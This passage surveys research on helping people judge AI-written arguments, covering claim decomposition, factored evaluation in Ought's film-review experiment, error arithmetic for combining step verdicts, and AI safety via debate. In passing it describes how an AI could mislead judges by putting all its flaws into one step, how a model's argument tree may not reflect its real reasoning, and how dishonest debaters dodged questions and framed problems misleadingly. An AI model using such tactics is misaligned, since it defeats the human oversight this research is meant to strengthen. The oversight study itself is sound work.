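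The briefs could also leave out an important part of a claim. One claim was that Social Security was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and that Franklin Roosevelt got the idea there. The questions in its brief covered what Social Security is, when Roosevelt implemented it and who invented it, but not where he got the idea. Still, about 45% of the online workers who received a human-written brief relied on it without using the search engine, and people who skipped the search engine were less accurate.

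*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) tried to cover such gaps with questions about what a political claim implies as well as what it states. The researchers asked people to rate how much the answers to each set of questions would help them judge the claim accurately. These ratings are weak evidence that the questions improve people's judgements, because Wen and colleagues' participants were bad at predicting which splits would help them.

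### Why splitting can lower accuracy

Automated results on splitting claims are mixed. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can hide a contradiction in the third. Checking each part separately should expose the contradiction.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared several methods of splitting claims and found that the stronger automated checkers were often less accurate when claims were split. On claims from Wikipedia, one good checker had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 80.0% without splitting, and between 71.1% and 76.8% with three different splitting methods. A much weaker checker scored 54.8% on whole claims and about 2 points higher with two of the methods.

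Hu and colleagues looked at cases where splitting a claim had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Some splits dropped key details or the logical link between two facts. Others produced vague fragments, repeated the same point or changed the meaning. According to one passage, the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, would depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. One method turned this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the factor affects. Another method dropped the sentence.

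They explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Splitting makes each judgement easier, but every extra part adds another chance of a bad split or a misleading search result. In their model, accuracy without splitting is A(whole) × (1 − e), where A(whole) is the checker's accuracy on whole claims and e is the chance of a search error. With splitting, it is A(parts) × (1 − E), where E covers mistakes in splitting and in all the searches.

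Breaking a claim into parts can help one checker and harm another. In an invented example, e is 2% and E is 10%. A weak checker is right 60% of the time on whole claims and 80% on parts, so their overall accuracy rises from 59% to 72%. A strong checker is right 90% of the time on whole claims and 93% on parts, and their overall accuracy drops from 88% to 84% because the easier judgements don't make up for the added mistakes.

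An experiment with passages of different lengths fits this explanation. For single-sentence claims, the checker's F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For six-sentence passages, it rose from 0.68 without splitting to 0.79 with two parts, then fell back to 0.68 with nine. Splitting also helped mainly on hard problems in the human repair study. A tree is probably worth building only for claims that the judge can't assess as a whole, and more parts are not always better.

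*MiniCheck* (2024) found that GPT-4 did about equally well with and without splitting claims into parts, but splitting took two to four times as long and cost correspondingly more.

#### Matching evidence to each part

Studies may disagree partly because they attach evidence to the parts of a claim in different ways. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split rumours from Twitter into subclaims and had people mark the sentences relevant to each one. A language model scored a macro-F1 of 0.564 on the whole claims and 0.627 when it received the subclaims with their matched sentences and the annotators' verdict on each. Repeating all the evidence under every subclaim gave no reliable gain. On another set of claims, where the model got no subclaim verdicts, this repetition lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

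With matched evidence but without the annotators' verdicts, however, the score was 0.549, slightly below the result for whole claims. A claim tree puts the relevant evidence under each subclaim, but judges still have to assess the subclaims correctly without being given the verdicts. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether such a breakdown helps human fact-checkers or just gives them more to process.

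### A sound tree and a faithful tree

A tree that a language model writes may show little about how the model reached its answer. In the repair study, Wen and colleagues had each program split into parts only after GPT-4 had written it, because GPT-4 wrote slightly worse programs when asked for split ones from the start. They accepted a split if the new version gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases. The split didn't show how GPT-4 had come up with the program, but people who only had to repair it didn't need to know that.

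A tree is sound if its evidence is accurate and every step holds. It is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Which one matters depends on the judge's purpose.

The official needs a sound tree to judge the claim. Suppose the AI guessed that the drug worked, because reports on new drugs usually reach that conclusion, and then looked for pages to cite. If all the evidence and every step hold up, the official can still accept the claim, just as a mathematician can accept a proof from someone who guessed the theorem first.

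To judge the model, a person needs a tree that faithfully shows how the model reached its claim. If the official wants to know whether to rely on the same AI for the next 50 reports, a sound tree for this one doesn't help her much, because the AI guessed this time and its next guess may be wrong. A faithful account of the guess would be far more useful to her, even though it doesn't support the claim.

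Faithfulness can also affect the verdict on the claim when the judge can't check everything. If the AI read the footnote on page 163 and gave it weight, a faithful tree would include it, and the official would learn the fact she was least likely to think of. But a faithful tree could still omit the footnote if the AI never noticed it.

A person can test whether a model's tree is faithful by changing something the tree relies on. Asking the model only produces another explanation to doubt. The official could give the AI a copy of the report in which page 92 shows equal numbers of admissions. If the AI still concludes that the drug reduced admissions, its answer probably didn't depend on the count. Programs that calculate a verdict from the tree, such as ArgLLM-App, avoid part of this problem because the formula produces the verdict. But a language model still supplies the starting scores,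 and nobody can see where those came from. Drawing a model's reasoning as a graph, as Graphionale does, doesn't make the graph faithful.

### Building the argument with the model

People can build a tree together with a model instead of receiving a finished one. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for doing this with a collection of documents. The system uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments, which separates a claim from its grounds (the evidence) and its warrant (the rule that makes the evidence relevant). Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier limits the claim, and a rebuttal gives conditions under which the claim may fail.

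The warrant is particularly useful because it gives a missing premise a place in the tree. In the drug example, someone would have to write down why complete records and a careful review mean that no admissions are missing, and in doing so might well ask whether the team counted every admission in those records.

A language model first extracts the parts of arguments from the documents, and this record stays fixed. People build their own argument in a separate workspace. The model can suggest evidence, warrants or rebuttals, but a suggestion enters the argument only when a person accepts it. People can also set aside a piece of evidence to see how much of the support depends on it.

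In one of the paper's demonstrations, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug improves patients' outcomes. GroundWork finds 16 supporting items and 4 opposing ones, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the human trial, 27.7% of patients on the combination with the new drug responded, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. The broad claim depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the documents states. GroundWork labels this warrant as inferred, and the researcher narrows the claim to mice. The example illustrates how a tree could expose a missing premise, but the designers chose the case and knew where the problem was.

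Their study with outside experts provides little evidence about accuracy. The researchers recruited four people through their professional networks: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. Each had one video session of about an hour, with questions about their work and a guided tour of the system. The experts didn't use the system to reach verdicts that could be checked against known right answers, and the study didn't compare it with another tool.

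Their comments did point to two problems for anyone who designs claim trees. The lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling can outweigh any number of lower-court rulings, so a person checking a claim needs to know how much weight a source carries as well as whether it supports the claim. The data analyst worried about handing over the work of organising documents, because that was how he or she came to understand them. A ready-made tree saves that work, but the person using it may then know too little about the material to notice what is missing. Vink and colleagues warn that a coherent structure doesn't prove the reasoning is sound, and they say GroundWork still needs to help people find missing evidence.

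## Judging each step separately and combining the verdicts

In factored evaluation, several judges each assess one step of a tree without seeing the rest, and a rule combines their answers into a verdict. Nobody has to understand the whole argument, so in principle the method could work for arguments too long for anyone to read. But a poor combining rule can produce a wrong verdict even when the individual judgments are good.

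### Ought's experiment with film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by Ought in January 2020, was an early and direct test with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning that the expert was at least 90% sure either way. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a tree to support the claim, even when it was false. A second expert read the review and tried to rebut each step using only quotations from it.

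The judges did not see the review. Some saw the root claim with its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its supporting quotations and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Every tree had three versions, with depths of 0 (the root claim alone), 1 and 2.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgments across 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average and about 7.5 judgments per step.

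Ought combined the judgments with a weakest-link rule, which accepts the root claim only if every step in the tree is accepted. A step was accepted if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates exceeded a set threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges more influence.

### How accurate the combined verdicts were

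| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, two more than the stated 49.)

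These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought picked the settings for each depth after seeing the data, choosing those that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The depth-0 column shows roughly how much this can add. Judges at that depth saw only the root claim and had no basis for judging it. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to guess, they got 20 of 51 right. Yet the fitted rule scores 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting everything.

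Other settings gave worse results at depth 2. Accuracy was 0.67 with the 1st percentile and a 29% threshold, 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, and 0.55 with the median and a 75% threshold. Few settings gave both high precision and high accuracy.

The best depth-2 setting is also strange, because with seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave. A typical tree had about 32 judgments, and a single very low one was enough to make the claim fail. Adding judges therefore makes every claim less likely to pass, so the 23% threshold probably wouldn't suit an experiment with twice as many.

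The experiment did not show that depth-2 trees work better than depth-1 trees. The deeper trees led to one more correct acceptance and one fewer wrong acceptance, a difference far too small to rule out chance. Judges of the top step in a depth-2 tree could also see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw up to 200 characters of quotations. Ought acknowledges both points and calls the comparison between depths one of the most interesting things to follow up.

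There is better evidence that the judges noticed problems in some of the false trees. When Ought scored each step by the 25th percentile of its judgments, nine of the 25 false trees had a step below 25%, compared with only one of the true trees. A step scored that low was therefore a useful warning, though most false trees had no such step.

The claims were also not a fair sample of what an AI system might assert. They were written by Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, built the trees themselves and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Ought hoped to move on to much longer texts and deeper trees. Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, posted on the forum LessWrong. A reader there, Wei Dai, later called the results not very conclusive and said he could find nothing more recent.

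### Why the judges went wrong

To study the mistakes, Ought used the middle setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed. (The accuracy figures for the same setting imply eight and twelve.)

In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. One of the claims, in simplified form, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It had four subclaims:

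- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

These subclaims look convincing together, but none of them states what the reviewer was glad about, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this missing premise, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation from the review and the review contains no sentence about gaps in the expert's argument. Step C of the drug tree is also missing a premise.

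Eight of the nine trees also had steps that were too complex, so judges still had to weigh fine points of wording. Three trees involved ambiguous or figurative language. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations in which a reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for that was scattered through the review and wouldn't fit into a short rebuttal.

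The twelve wrong rejections were due more to the trees than to the judges. The experts who built the trees made mistakes that contributed to eight of them, such as writing a subclaim that was more specific than necessary. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, a reviewer might convey that a film is good through a long, sympathetic description of its heroine's bad luck, without praising the film in any single sentence, and a few short quotations can't reproduce that effect.

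Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims, with their own supporting quotations, and using larger trees with simpler steps. It had not tried either. Written rebuttals seem more promising because they would have let the expert describe the gap in the China argument, while simpler steps don't help a judge notice missing information.

#### Doctors judging one sentence at a time

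*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a later study, points to the same conclusion. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. One version of the analysis used a weakest-link rule, counting a whole answer as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect.

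The physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated single sentences instead of whole answers. Agreement rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random ratings. But agreement about whether an answer was relevant to the question fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, and agreement about whether it disclosed the risks was low with both methods. Bologna and colleagues suggest that sentence-level rating works well for facts that a person can check one at a time, and less well for judgments that require comparing several passages or noticing an omission. Rating sentences also took almost twice as long, about 460 seconds per answer instead of 239.

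Six physicians can agree and still be wrong. These physicians could also see the rest of the answer while rating each sentence, which factored evaluation doesn't allow. Judges who see only one step would presumably find omissions even harder to notice.

### How errors add up

Some of the trouble comes from the weakest-link rule itself. Suppose that a judge wrongly rejects a sound step with probability a, and wrongly accepts a flawed step with probability b. A true claim with n sound steps passes only if the judges accept all of them:

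P(true claim passes) = (1 − a)^n

A false claim with one flawed step passes if one judge misses the flaw and the others accept the remaining n − 1 steps:

P(false claim passes) = b(1 − a)^(n−1)

If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps and wrongly accept 30% of flawed ones, a true claim in a five-step tree passes with probability 0.9^5, or 0.59, so they reject about two in five true claims. A false claim with one flawed step passes with probability 0.3 × 0.9^4, or 0.20.

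| Steps | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Accuracy if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 20% | 70% |
| 10 | 35% | 12% | 62% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% | 54% |

Judges reject more false claims when trees are longer, but only because they have more sound steps to reject by mistake. They are no better at finding the flaw. Dividing the first formula by the second gives (1 − a)/b, which doesn't depend on n. Here it equals 3, so if half the claims are true, three in four of the accepted claims are true at every length. Adding steps of the same difficulty therefore reduces the number of accepted claims without making an accepted claim more likely to be true.

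The health official in the first section, who reads the argument as a whole, accepts 80% of true claims and 35% of false ones. If half the claims were true, she would be right 72.5% of the time, slightly more often than the five-step tree.

A false claim is easier to catch when several of its steps are flawed. With two flawed steps out of five, it passes with probability 0.3² × 0.9³, or about 7%. An AI system would therefore be most likely to mislead the judges if it put all the flaws in its argument into one step.

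The formulas also give a rough idea of how well Ought's judges did on single steps. If every tree had 4.2 steps and every false tree had exactly one flaw, judges in the best depth-2 setting would have rejected about 19% of sound steps and accepted about 8% of flawed ones, though the second figure depends on a single false claim that passed. In the middle setting, they would have rejected about 15% of sound steps and accepted more than half of the flawed ones. The settings changed how strict the judges were as a group, but none made them both lenient with sound steps and strict with flawed ones.

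#### The assumption of independence

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that mistakes on different steps are independent, which is doubtful. A confusingly written tree may lead people to wrongly reject several steps. Some of Ought's participants also judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had influenced them.

If errors on different steps aren't independent, the two error rates only set limits on the share of claims that pass. With a = 0.1 and five steps, the share of true claims that pass ranges from 50%, if no tree gets more than one wrong rejection, to 90%, if the wrong rejections always fall on the same trees. With b = 0.3, between 0% and 30% of false claims pass. Mistakes that judges share, which a later section covers, can therefore let more true claims pass, but also more false ones.

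### When further splitting pays

The point of splitting a step is to make it easier to judge, so a and b should both fall as n rises. Whether this is enough depends on how far each of them falls. If half the claims are true, the two formulas combine into

accuracy = ½ + ½(1 − a)^(n−1)(1 − a − b)

Splitting improves accuracy if it increases the second term. Suppose someone splits each of the five steps in two.

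| | a | b | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 10% | 30% | 59% | 20% | 70% |
| Ten steps, flaws easier to spot | 10% | 10% | 35% | 4% | 65% |
| Ten steps, fewer wrong rejections | 5% | 30% | 60% | 19% | 70% |
| Ten steps, both | 5% | 10% | 60% | 6% | 77% |

In the second row, judges miss only a third as many flaws as before, but accuracy still drops. Even if they caught every flaw, accuracy would drop to 67%, because ten steps give them twice as many chances to reject a true claim. For judges to accept as many true claims as before, a has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so doubling the steps means halving a from 10% to about 5%.

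Someone who mainly wants to keep out false claims might still choose the second row. Only 4% of false claims pass, and 90% of accepted claims are true, up from 75%. However, almost two thirds of true claims are rejected. This may be acceptable if an expert reviews the rejected claims, but not if nobody has time to do so.

So the steps in a tree need to make sound reasoning, as well as flaws, easy to recognise. Poor construction contributed to two thirds of Ought's wrong rejections, which suggests that careful writing could make sound steps much easier to recognise.

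For machine checkers, the benefit of splitting depends heavily on the claim. *CREDENCE* found that splitting raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on a set of mostly single-fact claims and by 25.8 points on complex scientific claims. These figures come from one fairly small language model, so they indicate where people might benefit, but not by how much.

### Other ways to combine judgments

#### Multiplying the probabilities

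The weakest-link rule does not account for how small doubts accumulate. If ten steps each look 90% likely and the threshold is 50%, every step passes and the rule accepts the claim. But if the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten steps hold is only 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Multiplying the judges' estimates takes this into account. Ought's two questions provide the estimates needed, because one asks how likely the root claim is if the subclaims are true and the other asks how likely each subclaim is. In the drug example, judges might put the root claim at 95% if A, B and C are all true, and each of the three at 90%. The chance that the argument works is then 0.95 × 0.9³, or 69%. The root claim may be somewhat more likely than that, since a drug can reduce admissions even if the argument for it is bad.

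The drawback is that multiplication doesn't correct errors in the estimates. Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those whose claims were false. If the estimates are too high, their product will be too. In a long tree, the product also depends heavily on whether people habitually say 90% or 97%, since ten steps at 90% multiply to 35% and ten at 97% multiply to 74%.

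#### Several judges per step

Asking several people about each step evens out individual mistakes, but the effect depends on how their answers are combined. An example is the earlier five-step tree, with a = 10%, b = 30% and three judges per step who make independent mistakes.

| Rule for each step | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Accuracy if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
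| One judge decides | 59% | 20% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 87% | 19% | 84% |
| Any of three can reject | 21% | 1% | 60% |

A majority vote cuts wrong rejections of a sound step from 10% to under 3%, which saves most of the true claims from being wrongly rejected. It barely changes how many false claims pass, because it catches more flawed steps but also less often rejects a false claim over a step that is actually sound.

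Majority votes work only if most judges get the step right. If 60% of judges miss a certain flaw, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, and a larger panel misses it even more often. The China argument was probably a step that most judges get wrong. Ought found that using the average estimate for each step would have let more false claims through, which is presumably why its best depth-2 setting came so close to giving each judge a veto.

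*LongEval* (2023), a study of how people rate summaries of long texts, had three people give yes-or-no judgments on each small unit of a summary and then averaged them. The raters agreed more than when they rated whole summaries. An average makes sense for a summary, because nine correct statements out of ten are better than five. But an argument that needs all ten of its steps fails if one is unsound, even though the average would still be 90%.

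A majority vote across subclaims has the same weakness, and it isn't always clear which rule a study used. *CREDENCE* describes a majority vote in one passage and a stricter rule in another, where one refuted subclaim refutes the whole claim. A claim with two supported subclaims and one refuted subclaim would pass under the first rule but fail under the second.

The stricter rule also allows a verdict of "uncertain" on the whole claim when no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain. Akhter and colleagues found that mistaken labels on subclaims did much less damage to a machine checker's final verdicts when they were abstentions than when they were confident and wrong. Being able to answer "uncertain" could also help human judges, because someone who can't tell whether a step holds would no longer have to guess and risk rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one.

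#### Scoring the tree with software

A program can also combine the scores from the bottom of the tree upwards, as ArgLLM-App does. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds direct comparisons between arguments. One language model writes the arguments, and a second gives each a strength between 0 and 1. The second model also compares every supporting argument with every opposing one and picks the more persuasive of each pair. The system turns these results into a second set of scores and blends the two sets.

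To score a claim, the system multiplies together (1 − strength) for all the supporting arguments, does the same for the opposing arguments, and subtracts the second product from the first to get α. If α is zero or negative, support is at least as strong as opposition, and the claim's starting score t becomes t − α(1 − t). If α is positive, the score becomes t − αt. The system repeats this up the tree and labels the root claim true if its final score exceeds 0.5.

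This formula treats each supporting argument as a separate reason that could be enough by itself. Suppose the official applied it to the drug tree with t = 0.5 and strengths of 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. With no opposing argument, the second product is 1, so α = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) − 1 = −0.992 and the score is 0.996. The claim depends on C, but C's low strength hardly affects the score. Even an opposing argument with a strength of 0.9, based on page 163, would only lower the score to 0.546, and the program would still label the claim true. The formula suits a claim with several independent lines of support, but the weakest-link rule fits the argument's logic better when the claim needs every subclaim.

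Wadhwa and colleagues tested the system without human judges on three sets of medical and general claims, about half of them true. The system often helped the smaller models. But the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on every set when asked just for an answer or for step-by-step reasoning, scoring 82.4% against the system's 75.8% on one set of general-knowledge questions.

Adding a second level to the trees made the system much less accurate, by 13 to 18 percentage points with the largest model. With an older scoring method that doesn't use the pairwise contests, the second level barely reduced accuracy on two of the sets and improved it on the third, so the problem seems to be how the system scores deeper trees rather than the depth itself.

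### Limiting a person's errors check by check

None of these rules comes with a guarantee, because nobody knows a and b in advance. Zhang and colleagues ask under what conditions a person's checks would provide one. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier by answering its questions. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who can make mistakes.

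The main example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that no speaker has overlapping sessions. In each round she picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with fixed records. She rejects the claim if any check fails.

The guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always lets a false claim pass. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

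1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser multiplies these limits from round to round and accepts the claim once the product is at or below her chosen error rate, say 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that she then accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, however the AI adapts its answers. Her chance of accepting a true claim is at least the chance that the AI answers every question adequately and she carries out every check correctly. This minimum shrinks with each round, so a review can be too long as well as too short. In one of their examples, only reviews of 2 to 11 checks keep wrong acceptances under 10% and wrong rejections under 20%.

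The schedule review differs from the weakest-link arithmetic because every check has a fresh chance of exposing any conflict, so adding checks makes false claims fail more often for the right reason. In a tree, the flaw sits in one step, and only the judges of that step can find it.

Several small checks can do better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two large tables of numbers: redoing the whole multiplication, or running five quick random tests that each catch a wrong product at least half the time. They allow both methods the same total effort and aim to accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of correct ones. Under their assumptions about how difficult each method is, the full multiplication accepts at most 6.2% of wrong products and rejects at most 6.2% of correct ones. For the five tests, the limits are 3.3% and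 8.9%, so only they meet both targets. Four tests would accept too many wrong products, and six would reject too many correct ones. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as they assume, it would meet both targets too.

The result is much worse for the schedule review. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, a random draw finds the conflict 1 time in 100. If the organiser does 90% of her checks correctly, she needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target. If she follows her own hunches in four rounds out of five and draws at random in the fifth, she needs 1,663, because the proof counts only the random draws as chances to find the conflict. Going through all 100 requirements once would be far quicker, but it would need its own analysis of her mistakes.

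No people took part in this work, but Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. The questioner used neither prescribed checks nor the rule for accepting a claim, so the guarantees didn't apply. The results varied with the task and the pair of models. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted, without any revision, 15% of a stronger model's wrong initial answers and 67% of its correct ones. On a harder set, it accepted 32% of wrong answers and only 25% of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder claims, but the simulations can't confirm this.

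The proof requires the value of c to hold in every round, whatever has happened before, including the person's own earlier mistakes. That is harder to establish than independence between mistakes, which the proof doesn't assume. An experiment like Ought's can measure the average success rate across many judges, but that isn't enough. In the drug example, the official could check one of the four steps at random in each round, but if she accepts step C the first time she sees it, she will probably accept it again, so repeating the check adds little. The schedule also comes with a complete list of the ways it could be wrong. Nobody has such a list for the clinical trial, and one drawn up from the AI's tree would leave out the patients who stopped taking their tablets.

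## Letting an opponent choose which branch the judge checks

A judge who has time to check only one step of a tree needs a good way to choose which one. In debate, a second AI system makes that choice as it tries to prove the first system wrong. Much of the theory since 2018 deals with opponents that don't know where the flaw is or have limited computing power.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue in this way, without listing every beach, climate and air fare, until one of them has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. A debater that abandons its line of argument, for instance by switching from Alaska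 to Hawaii, loses.

This single line of argument can stand in for the full tree because each side would exploit the other's weak moves. If Alaska were a poor answer, the opponent could win by naming a better one, so a debater does best to start with the best answer it knows. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players is still evidence about which moves were good. Their argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say researchers have to test in each setting.

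The judge also has to follow the unusual rule that one successful attack on a single point settles the debate. Irving and colleagues worry that people will resist this rule. If a debater makes a moving point and a weaker one, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

### What the theorem covers

A debate can settle a question that the judge could never work through, such as how many of the first 1,048,576 whole numbers are prime. The judge can test one number but not a million. One debater, the defender, states a total, and the other, the opponent, says it is wrong. The defender must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after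 20 rounds a single number is left for the judge to test.

Irving and colleagues prove the much more general result that debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. A judge who can only check one finished solution, with no opponent, is limited to a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller.

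The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take unlimited computing power, and that the judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its rule. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge with limited time can still reach a correct verdict, but we can't use it to predict how often a person would.

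### The image experiment

Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from 4 or 6 randomly chosen pixels. In the debates, two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar names its digit first | Debate, liar can change its digit |
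|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

These gains are large, especially since the liar won if any of the nine wrong digits fooled the judge. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit.

But the experiment provides little evidence about people. A revealed pixel is always genuine, like the verified quotations in the story experiments, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show. The programs could also try out moves on the judge in advance, which real debaters can't do with a person.

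Irving and colleagues played a similar game informally with people, who debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. They reported that lying successfully was extremely hard, but gave no figures and left formal tests to later work.

### A recursive debate about the drug trial

In the drug example, a recursive debate might go as follows:

1. The defender claims that the trial shows the drug reduced hospital admissions. It gives subclaims A (the groups were alike at the start), B (the count was clearly lower in the drug group) and C (the count left no admissions out).
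2. The opponent can dispute A, B, C or the step from all three to the root claim. It has read the footnote on page 163, so it disputes C. The debate leaves A and B behind.
3. The defender supports C with C1 (hospitals sent in records for all 1,000 patients) and C2 (two doctors reviewed every admission on the list).
4. C1 and C2 are accurate, so the opponent would lose by disputing either. It objects to the step from them to C, because the trial team ignored admissions after a patient stopped taking the tablets.
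5. The defender denies this. The opponent quotes the footnote, the official opens page 163, and the opponent wins.

A cleverer defender would accept the footnote at step 5 but argue that hospital admissions after treatment shouldn't count, which would move the dispute down another level. The opponent could reply that 35 of the people who stopped because of side effects later went into hospital, so leaving them out may hide harm done by the drug. The official would then have to decide whether those admissions should count, a narrower question that takes more judgement than opening a page.

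At step 4 the opponent describes the gap in its own words, which Ought's quotation-only rebuttals didn't allow.

If the opponent had missed the footnote and disputed A instead, the defender would have won by showing the official pages 31 and 48, and the false root claim would have stood.

### What one path costs

Suppose a larger tree has four levels below the root, and each claim above the bottom level has three subclaims. The bottom level then has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 claims, and a judge checking the whole argument would have to check them all. In a debate, the opponent chooses one subclaim at each of the four levels, and the judge checks only the last one chosen. With ten levels, the bottom would have 59,049 claims, and the opponent would make ten choices, but the judge would still check one claim.

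This saving depends on the opponent knowing where the flaw is. Suppose one of the 81 claims is false. An opponent that picks the right branch 80% of the time at each level will reach the false claim in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of debates. An opponent that guesses will reach it in 1 debate out of 81, so the official would do as well picking a claim at random. When the opponent misses the false claim, she checks a sound one and rules for the defender. A weak opponent can therefore make a false argument look as if it has survived a serious challenge.

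Elizabeth Barnes, who ran early trials of debate at OpenAI, made a similar point in a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of the AI research podcast AXRP. She explained that the record of one debate is convincing only if the judge can assume that the claims nobody challenged were correct.

### OpenAI's trials with people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. They repeatedly ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and changed the rules (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). They mostly used puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics than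 they did.

#### Free-form debates

At first, the debaters took turns writing free-form messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the debates to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read only one explanation or none. They dropped this plan partly because they doubted the workers would be careful enough. But the debates didn't work reliably even with very capable judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

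The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with other questions. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. A dishonest debater could also frame the problem misleadingly and then make a series of individually true statements about it.

Barnes told Filan that better reading comprehension wouldn't be enough to fix this. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can.

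#### Explicit claims and recursion

The team therefore made debaters set out their arguments as separate claims. In each round, both sides simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four short claims, then objected to parts of each other's. They wrote at the same time because an honest debater who only attacked the other side's argument seemed to do worse than one who also made a case. Each debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the whole subject of the next round, and the judge's verdict on the final round decided the debate. This stopped the dishonest side from changing the subject.

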